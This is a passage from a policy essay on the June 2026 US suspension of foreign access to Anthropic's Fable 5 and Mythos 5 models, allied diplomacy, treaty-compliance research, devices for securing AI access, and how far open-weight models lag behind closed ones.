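President Macron pressed hardest. Newsday (2026) reports that he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. France would meanwhile spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that access was in the mutual interest of Europe and the United States because their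 financial systems are connected. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology's potential to be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said in Dublin, on his way to the summit, that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". He concluded that countries should "build out and diversify", as ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports. Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.

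India's prime minister, Narendra Modi (2026), attended as a guest and argued for a wider group, saying that all democratic countries should have access to such models to protect their critical information infrastructure. He also said that AI's benefits must reach every country in the Global South, according to the text published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu (2026). Many poor states are not democracies by most measures, so under these proposals they could receive some of the benefits without access to the models. Somebody would also have to decide which governments counted as democratic.

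The company heads spoke more about rules than about access. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" and proposed an international forum to set testing standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, wanted democracies to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, so that China would not be in second place. Cohere would benefit, since it sells AI systems that customers can own and run themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Macron, who had discussed options for European access with him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

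The summit ended without an agreement on access. Japan Today reports that the leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron expected progress on access in the coming weeks. The White House said only that it was in touch with its allies and still wanted to resolve its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

The allies had a reasonable argument but little immediate leverage. Foreign users had lost the models in one evening, while lost sales might take years to hurt American companies. Several G7 members supply equipment or materials that American AI companies need, but none is known to have threatened to withhold them over the order. Withholding them would have been a drastic response to a dispute that might end within weeks.

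### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign citizens who worked for these institutions or for Anthropic could also use the model, so an Indian engineer at an approved American company regained access before the Indian government did.

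The exemption suggests that officials had come to treat the employer's security as more important than the user's nationality. If so, an equally secure power company in an allied country would seem to pose a similar risk, which supports the idea discussed at Evian, though American authorities can inspect and punish a company at home more easily than one abroad.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In his letter, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to new models for testing,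 and computing power for its research.

| Users | From 9 June | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general public, in the United States and abroad | Fable 5 | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| Approved US institutions | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for some | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | Fable 5; possibly Mythos 5 | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5; return of Mythos 5 unconfirmed |

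Fable 5 returned in a slightly more restricted form. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Foreign customers had no part in the talks that produced this compromise.

It is less clear who regained Mythos 5 abroad. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to US organisations and was still working with the government to expand access to other domestic and international partners. The next day, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that both models were available again to their respective users. Anthropic also added a note that access had been restored, but it did not name any foreign organisation that had regained Mythos 5. The European Union had been seeking access to Mythos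 to study its implications, but the published terms of the settlement did not promise it access.

Pressure from allies may have helped, but Lutnick's conditions concerned only Anthropic's conduct. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also signed a letter asking him to lift the restrictions, and four members of Congress, two from each party, demanded the legal and factual basis for the order. Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement anyway, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

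American customers also lost access to the models, which gave them a strong reason to complain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises businesses to review whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If AI companies learn to distinguish foreign users from Americans, a future order could cut off only foreign users, who would then lose their most influential allies in getting it reversed.

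### A release framework that other governments cannot read

The executive order of 2 June has become the basis for a more regular system. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directs security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and create a framework for models that qualify. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. This American programme shares a name with the Evian proposal, but it concerns when and to whom a company releases a new model and guarantees nothing to foreign governments.

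On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Customers abroad had to wait, as did most Americans, but because OpenAI had agreed to the delay, there was no order to challenge in court.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a frequent critic of President Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports its point. According to S&P Global, he told Congress that any company tempted to ignore the order's process now knew his bureau could restrict the spread of its models.

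The secrecy creates a particular problem for allies. In October, Adam Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public could not tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A British or Japanese agency that wants to test an American model before release therefore can't be sure whether the developer would need Washington's permission to agree.

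The government has good reason to keep the details of its cyber tests secret, since they could help someone design a model or an attack to avoid detection. But publishing a rule on whether allied governments may receive early access would reveal little about the tests and would let those governments plan.

### What would have protected the excluded states

A supply contract with Anthropic would not have bound the US government, so only a promise from the government itself could have protected foreign users on 12 June. India had joined Pax Silica, the American coalition on AI supply chains, four months earlier, but this did not exempt it from the order.

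The United States could not realistically promise never to suspend a public model. Even a long notice period could be dangerous, because attackers could exploit a fault before the developer fixed it. A government could more easily promise continued access to a limited group of foreign defenders it had already vetted. It would know who they are and could inspect their security, and they need the models most when attacks are likely.

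Equal treatment would be another modest commitment. When the United States restored Mythos 5 to American infrastructure operators, it could have applied the same security criteria to allied operators and admitted those that passed. A written rule requiring this would still have let the government act on the first day, but foreign hospitals and power companies would have had a way to regain access on the fifteenth day. The rule could also have required officials to tell allied governments, in confidence if necessary, what the risk was and what would end the suspension. A treaty would probably still contain a security exception, but the supplying state would at least have to explain how it was using that exception.

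Without such a commitment, foreign governments can reduce their dependence only by changing suppliers. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that suddenly cutting off all foreign use of the best models showed that the strategy behind the American AI Exports Program was no longer relevant to decision makers in Washington. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argues that the order fuelled ambitions for "AI sovereignty" in many parts of the world. The quick reversal makes both judgments look somewhat overstated, and the episode alone does not show how many governments have since changed suppliers.

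Changing suppliers protects a country only if the new supplier is outside the same government's reach. During the suspension, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models or to OpenAI's, and many probably lost little. That worked because the order named only two models. If Washington restricted every American model with similar abilities, a ministry with contracts at three American companies would lose access to all three companies' restricted models, and would need a model from another country or one already running on its own hardware.

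## Whether binding promises are kept more often

A treaty on access would have given the states that lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 grounds for a legal complaint, but it would have protected their users only if the United States had complied. Governments comply with most treaties they sign, but many of those treaties require little, and researchers disagree about how much the legal duty itself contributes to compliance.

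### Which treaties have worked

The broadest review of the evidence is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with one of Hoffman's co-authors.

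The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the meta-analysis converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A small effect can therefore have a higher Z-statistic than a large one if its study has much more data. The pooled results are better evidence of whether treaties worked than of how large their effects were.

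Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but the team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. These are averages, so an individual treaty, such as the ozone agreement, could still have succeeded. Outcomes sometimes worsened. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that this may be because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

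In the five weaker fields, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses. One likely reason is that trade agreements exchange concessions, as *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out, so each side has something to lose if the other stops complying. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, and neither would a promise to give poor countries free use of a model. A deal that swapped model access for memory chips would be closer to a trade agreement.

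Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also did better. This is encouraging for an access agreement among a few allies, but such an agreement would leave out most of the states that need access.

Hoffman and colleagues compared countries with and without treaties. They did not compare binding promises with non-binding promises of the same thing, so their results do not show that a summit declaration would have done better.

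### States sign what they already intend to do

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally high but doubt that this shows much about whether treaties change behavior. If nine of ten signatories keep a treaty, but eight of those nine would have acted the same way without it, the treaty changed the conduct of only one state. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, explains why this is common. Governments are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be, so they negotiate treaties that mostly confirm what they already do. An access treaty could do the same. If American companies already sell to customers in a hundred countries, the United States could keep a promise to permit those sales without changing its policy, until a crisis gave it a reason to block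 them.

States choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard for researchers to tell whether a treaty changes their behaviour. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this to testing a drug on people who decided for themselves whether to take it. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a state agrees not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The share of future signatories with such restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signing, so most of the change came before the legal duty began.

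An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries and found that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. But a government's commitment to open markets, which can't be measured directly, might lead it both to sign and to comply. Von Stein used linked equations for signing and later behaviour to estimate how much such hidden factors influence both. The estimated effect of signing fell to 13 points, and she concluded that the legal duty did little by itself.

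Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of this fall came from other changes to the model, such as the way it handled time. With those held constant, correcting for hidden factors reduced the effect only from about 14 to 10 points for countries that had just had restrictions. They then used matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that have similar measured characteristics, and got results close to the original 27 points. Matching avoids some of von Stein's statistical assumptions, but it cannot rule out a hidden difference in political will.

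They also argue that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still help keep them to their promises later, when they are tempted to break them. A government that changes its policy before signing may be doing so because it plans to sign. Hoffman and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the effects were largest around signing, much smaller after ratification and absent once treaties came into force. Selection could also produce this pattern if governments sign just after changing policy for other reasons.

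The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness. Spilker (2012) argues that research on trade agreements with human rights conditions does not account for countries weighing the consequences before they join. If governments that expect to be punished stay out, a treaty with penalties will look effective partly because of which governments joined.

Selection can still be useful to a recipient, because a signature helps identify governments that mean to keep their promises. But it is less useful for AI than for currency rules, because a recipient can choose between only two leading states.

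### The case for non-binding commitments

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) explains why governments often prefer promises without full legal force. Binding agreements take longer to negotiate because mistakes have serious consequences, and they limit what a government can do in circumstances it cannot foresee. Legislatures may also have to approve them. In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A non-binding text can take effect at once, and governments can revise it as they learn. An AI treaty that named a model or a number of chips would probably be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

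Governments may also promise more when the promise is not legally binding. In an earlier article, *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), Raustiala argues that states often make up for an agreement's legal force by weakening its content or the checks on compliance. For example, binding treaties on North Sea pollution had produced little, so in 1987 ministers from the surrounding countries adopted a political declaration that aimed to roughly halve discharges of several pollutants by 1995. Most countries met the target for phosphorus, but not for nitrogen.

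Other non-binding texts have achieved much less. Under the World Health Organization's 2010 code on recruiting health workers, rich countries should avoid draining staff from poor ones. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* interviewed people involved in recruitment in four high-income countries four years after the code's adoption. Most reported that it had not significantly changed policy. A study at eleven months had found the same. The code resembles a promise of AI access more closely than the North Sea declaration does, because the countries that have to change are not the ones that benefit.

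Evidence for the usual argument that soft law attracts more states is mixed. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) found that precise obligations deterred states from joining environmental treaties, but promises of assistance attracted them. A binding treaty that helps its members could therefore draw more states than one that requires and offers little.

States sometimes follow rules they never accepted as law. The United States declined to sign the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, but *Why States Follow the Rules* (2006) notes that President Reagan announced the next year that the country would follow the parts on traditional uses of the ocean. Those parts already suited the United States because they protected its shipping and navy. Reagan rejected the part on deep-sea mining, which would have shared revenue with other countries and obliged mining companies to transfer technology.

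Abbott and Snidal see most value in binding rules where one party could gain a lot by breaking its word after others have relied on it. AI access fits, because a health ministry, for example, has to build its services before it knows whether access will last. One sensible compromise would be to set the amounts of access in political pledges that governments renew each year, and reserve the treaty for duties that will not go out of date, such as giving notice before cutting off access and explaining why.

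### How a binding clause can still fail

The nuclear treaty's duty to "facilitate" exchange is so vague that a supplier can hardly break it. But even a precise clause will probably come with a security exception. The best-known exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's treaty on trade in goods. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including the supply of armed forces and a "war or other emergency in international relations".

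For decades governments disputed whether anyone could review a state's use of this exception. A panel first decided the question in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel rejected Russia's claim that only Russia could judge its own security needs. It held that a panel could decide whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. Beyond that, a state has wide discretion, as long as it acts in good faith and its measures have some plausible connection to the security interest. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly qualified as an emergency.

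The United States lost on the same test in 2022. It had defended its steel and aluminium tariffs as a response to worldwide overproduction, but panels did not consider the overproduction serious enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States was blocking appointments to it. The appeal left the rulings without effect.

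If an AI treaty copied the GATT's security exception (Article XXI), a supplier that stopped access because of a flaw in a model's safeguards might struggle to show an "emergency in international relations". The supplier would have a better argument if the model could help foreign armed forces. In either case, a panel would take months or years to rule.

Negotiators could make the exception narrower by leaving out the words "it considers". The International Court of Justice treated the absence of those words as important in 1986, when it ruled on a friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua that allowed only "necessary" security measures. The court decided for itself what was necessary and found that the American trade embargo was not. But the United States did not accept the judgment, and it had already given notice to end the treaty when it imposed the embargo.

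Most treaties allow members to leave, so the protection a binding promise gives a recipient depends on the notice period. President Trump left the non-binding nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and sanctions returned in stages over six months. The next year his government left a binding missile treaty with Russia, which also took six months. Leaving the Paris climate agreement took longer because members could not give notice for its first three years and then had to wait another year. Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017 but could not complete it until November 2020. A similar delay would give foreign hospitals time to change AI suppliers, though a supplier that invoked a security exception could still cut them off immediately.

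New governments can also stop carrying out a treaty without leaving it. American courts apply a later federal statute over an earlier treaty, so Congress can override a promise of access in domestic law, though the United States would still be in breach of international law. India's Tarapur reactors lost their American fuel after Congress passed such a statute.

A treaty also does not bind companies unless they sign contracts of their own, as vaccine makers would under the pandemic agreement. Even with a contract, an AI company could deliver less than the recipient expected. For instance, if the contract covered the best model on sale, the company could keep a stronger one for its own research.

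### Devices that make a promise harder to break

Because law has these weaknesses, a recipient may want something that the supplier cannot easily take away.

| Device | What the recipient gains | Who can still defeat it | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A permanent copy of one model | The developer or its government, by withholding the next model | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |
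| Local hosting | A model and chips on its own soil | Whoever controls the keys, updates or spare parts | More places from which to steal weights |
| Weights in escrow | A claim to a stored copy | The supplying government, by forbidding the deposit or updates to it | Release of a model that the supplier withdrew for good reason |
| Prepaid supply contract | Reserved capacity and a claim for compensation | The supplying government, by ordering the company to stop | Pressure to keep a faulty model in service |
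| Shared reserve of compute | Emergency computing power | The host state, or other members that need it at the same time | One site that attackers could disable during a crisis |
| Mutual dependence | A way to retaliate | A supplier with stockpiles or substitutes | A dispute over access could spread to other trade |

Publishing a model's weights is the firmest of these for that model. A developer could extend the protection to later models by committing to publish the weights of each one a fixed time after its release, perhaps eighteen months. Recipients would always be behind the frontier, but by a known amount. The developer could still break the commitment before each publication date, and its government might insist that it do so if the weights were too dangerous to publish.

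Local hosting involves a trade-off between protecting the model from theft and securing the host's access to it. To stop the host's staff from copying a model, the developer can keep the weights encrypted except inside approved chips, which need a key to run them. If the developer holds the key, it can still shut the model down. If the host holds the key, its access is more secure, but the weights are easier to steal. They could divide the key so that neither can use it alone, but then either side could stop the service.

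Escrow is meant to avoid this choice by giving a copy of the model to a neutral custodian. Software buyers already use it in case a vendor goes bankrupt. For AI, the custodian could split the decryption key among five institutions in different countries and require any three to agree before release. The agreement would have to define the event that triggers release, such as a cut-off of more than thirty days that an arbitrator finds unjustified. Defining it is hard, since a supplier may cut off a model because it is dangerous, and an automatic release would give more people access to it. The custodian would need experts who could tell a political cut-off from a genuine safety recall. The supplier would also have to deposit new versions regularly, or the recipient would receive an obsolete model.

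Prepayment gives a customer priority, as rich countries' early vaccine orders did, but it also puts the customer's money at risk. Suppose a government pays $120 million in advance for two years of service at $5 million a month, and the service stops after six months. The company then holds $90 million for service it hasn't delivered. The government would do better to place the money with a bank that pays the company monthly, and to require the company to deposit a bond that it forfeits if it fails to deliver. A bond may deter the company from dropping a small customer for a richer one, but it will not deter the company's home government from stopping the service if it believes its security is at stake. The company will want a clause that excuses it in that case.

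A shared reserve of compute would work somewhat like the international uranium bank, with two disadvantages. Uranium keeps for decades, while AI chips become outdated within years. The uranium bank is also designed for one customer losing its supply at a time. The June order cut off every foreign user on the same evening, so a reserve that could serve one of ten members would have left most of them waiting. The reserve would also need models that its members had the right to run, which at present are mainly open-weight models.

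Mutual dependence is the only device that ensures a cut-off also harms the supplying state. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold lithography machines, and South Korea memory chips. But withholding machines would take longer to do harm than cutting off AI access, because a chipmaker can keep running the machines it already has, while a hospital notices the loss of an API within minutes. Retaliation would also hurt Dutch and Korean companies, and the United States claims control over some foreign equipment that contains American parts. The threat is more credible if several suppliers make it together and agree beforehand what would trigger it. Low-income states would have to rely on the other devices or on allies.

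For a service that people depend on every day, the best combination is probably an ordinary API contract with a tested open-weight model on local hardware as a fallback. The fallback only has to keep the service running until the government finds another supplier, so it need not match the frontier model. It also adds little security risk, because the weights are already public.

### What players did in simulated AI races

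No government has yet had to decide whether to honour a large promise to share very advanced AI. The nearest evidence comes from role-playing games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. They choose policies and research projects, some in secret, as AI advances towards a level that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

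Few games produced an agreement to slow that technology down or develop it jointly, and players often broke the agreements they made. In some games the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or defect, and made cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification. At least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. Agreements also tended to break down when a Republican American president succeeded a Democrat, which fits the concern about promises that outlast the government that made them.

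Gruetzemacher and colleagues call compliance a central challenge for agreements to share the benefits of advanced AI. They imagine that China has promised to let Western states build their own systems if it develops advanced AI first, and ask what would stop it from breaking that promise once it had done so. They think preventing this would take technical measures inside the AI systems themselves, with outside oversight during development to confirm they were in place. The oversight would require access to some of the most secret work a state does.

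Devices that rely on secure weights or supply chains also did poorly in the games. Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events, so a supplier who placed copies of its weights abroad would give thieves more targets. Disruptions to chip supplies slowed AI development without stopping it, and increased mistrust. A threat to withhold components might therefore delay AI development but make the relationship more hostile.

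These results are weak evidence about real governments. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players were mostly in Britain and the United States, and many worked on AI or were training to. They knew the game would end, so they had less reason than a real government to protect a reputation for keeping promises. The rules also gave players the option to act in secret and sometimes an explicit chance to defect, which may have made secrecy and defection more common.

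Nobody played a recipient state, which is the larger limitation for questions of access. The designers had tried adding other teams in early versions, but teams without advanced AI research, or authority over companies that did it, had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome. The games therefore show how rivals treat promises to each other during a race, but not whether a leading state would keep supplying AI to hospitals in a country that posed no threat to it, where it would gain much less by breaking the promise.

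## What access does to the capability gap

If a leading state kept its promise and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI supplied every country with their best models on the day of release, an accountant in Dhaka could use the same systems as one in Dallas. But Bangladesh would still have far fewer AI chips and engineers than the United States, and fewer people who could test a model or respond to an attack. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest how much of each gap comes from a lack of access.

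### Use and computing power

More than one billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN scientific panel's July 2026 report, as summarised in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Use is very uneven. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft bases its country estimates on its own product data, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access.

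Six months earlier, the figures had been 22.9 per cent in the North and 13.1 per cent in the South. Microsoft described the change as a widening divide, and the gap did grow from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. But use grew by about 8 per cent in both groups, so the North's rate stayed at roughly 1.75 times the South's.

The United States came 24th in Microsoft's ranking, at 28.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates (64 per cent) and Singapore (61 per cent) led it, although neither has a company at the frontier. A country can therefore close the usage gap and still depend on foreign developers.

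User counts also don't show how much each person uses AI. Anthropic's Economic Index compared each country's share of Claude use in August 2025 with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of that population, India's was about a quarter, and Nigeria's was a fifth. Per working-age person, Singaporeans therefore used Claude more than 20 times as much as Nigerians. These figures cover only one company's product, and Nigerians may use cheaper or free alternatives.

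Computing power is more concentrated than use. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the UN panel's figures for the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. In 2025, the countries outside the United States and China had 10 per cent of this capacity, though almost four-fifths of humanity lives in them. The United States had about 140 times as much per person as they did. These figures may overstate how much computing power the other countries control, because they are based on where a cluster is located, and an American company may own a cluster in Abu Dhabi.

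### How far behind the free models are

States that lack guaranteed access to the best closed models can download open-weight ones, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows what a promise of frontier access would add. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measures this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

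The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, Epoch AI estimates. The cost of a delay in points is then

points behind = points gained per year × months of delay ÷ 12

When the frontier rises by 15 points a year, a four-month delay leaves a user 5 points behind (15 × 4 ÷ 12). Before April 2024, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year, and the same delay left a user less than 3 points behind. A recipient whose access always comes four months late therefore falls further behind when progress speeds up, even if the supplier changes nothing.

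Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. At 15 points of progress a year, that lag would be 5 points, but the measured gap was 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the extra 3 points comes from Epoch AI's lenient test for catching up, which treats an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months, or 7.5 points. Six months is therefore the better figure for a government deciding what it would lose by relying on downloads.

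Other tests give broadly similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills. It found that on short tasks the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used another general index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found a shorter lag.

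| Who measured | What the tests covered | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, mid-2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
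| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The lag shows no clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. That estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen, and the leading companies do not always release their most capable models. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models' abilities, so its measured lag may be a little too long.

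Many users are further behind than the lag suggests, because the largest open models need a rack of expensive chips. Models small enough to run on a good home computer match the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI. A clinic with such a computer could therefore be up to 15 points behind, while a ministry that rented a data centre would be about 8 points behind.

Developers outside the leading states lag even further behind. Mistral, a French company, had the highest score of any such developer in Epoch AI's table in the first half of 2026. Its Medium 3.5 model scored 142.5 in April, days after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7. The best American model had passed Mistral's score 16 months earlier. The table omits many national models, so a better one may exist. But engineers in France could download a Chinese model that month that was more capable than the best French one.

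### What foreign users lost in June 2026

The index also gives a rough measure of the harm from the American order that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare it with alternatives available to foreign users during the 18-day suspension.

| Alternative | Score | Points behind Fable 5 | Months of progress at 15 points a year |
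|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, from OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | Less than 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic | 157.7 | 4.8 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, open weights, from 16 June | 152.0 | 10.5 | 8 |

A customer who could switch to GPT-5.5 Pro lost almost nothing in general ability. The 0.8-point difference is well within the uncertainty of both scores, so GPT-5.5 Pro may have been the better model. A company that had built its software around Claude and moved down to Opus 4.8 lost about four months of progress. If the order had covered all American models of similar ability, foreign users would have dropped to a model like GLM-5.2, more than 10 points lower.

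That fallback improved quickly. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, whose score of 157.3 halved the gap to Fable 5, and promised to publish the model's weights by the end of the month. How much a state would lose from a cut-off can therefore change greatly from one release to the next.

The index is less useful for cyber defence because it averages results across many subjects, so a large lead in one barely changes the overall score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The uncertainty is wide, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview. Still, a power company that replaced Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 probably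 gave up several months of progress in cyber capability.

One benchmark in the same study tests whether models can carry out an entire simulated attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of attempts, Mythos Preview in 29.2 and Opus 4.8 in 16.6. Foreign partners who kept Mythos Preview during the suspension would have lost relatively little, while any who had to fall back on Opus 4.8 would have had a model that succeeded less than half as often as Mythos 5. The newest models may stand out most on long tasks like these. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex.

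However, these benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a known fault, while defenders care more about finding faults to repair. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos was a leap forward in finding faults. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262 per cent above their 2025 average, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free model use for the search. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor fault and raised four false alarms. A defender with a slightly older model and a large budget might do almost as well.

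Delays in access matter more to cyber defenders than to most users. A hospital that gets a better note-taking model four months late is only slightly inconvenienced. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models in cyber skills as preparation time, when defenders with closed models can find and fix faults before anyone can download a similarly capable model without safeguards. This period is already short, at four to seven months. Organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had missed the first eight weeks, and could have lost nearly three more to the suspension. A country with access only to open models gets no preparation time, because attackers can download the same models on the same day.

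### Testing models and responding to attacks

According to The National, the UN panel warned in July that many countries cannot independently evaluate the most advanced systems. Capacity to respond to incidents is also uneven. The World Bank counts six incident-response teams across the 25 low-income countries, so at least 19 of those countries have none.

AISI's work gives an idea of what a testing body needs. Its researchers wrote 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and built simulated company networks for models to attack. One network has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One attempt by Opus 4.6 cost about $85 in model use, so ten would cost less than $1,000. Most governments could afford that, but they would find it much harder to recruit people who can design the networks and tell why a model got stuck.

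Some kinds of access help testers more than others. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking permission, and AISI points out that some safety research requires the weights. With a closed model, the developer decides what testers can access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, says that organisations must apply to use Mythos, which lacks the public version's cyber and biology safeguards. A foreign government that can use only the public version can check whether its safeguards hold, but cannot easily find out what the model could do if they failed.

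Ordinary response work, such as installing updates, also becomes more valuable as attackers get better models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A country whose ministries take months to install updates would be exposed for far longer than one that installs them overnight. Access to a frontier model would not remove this problem unless someone also installed the updates.

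### Why users do not become developers

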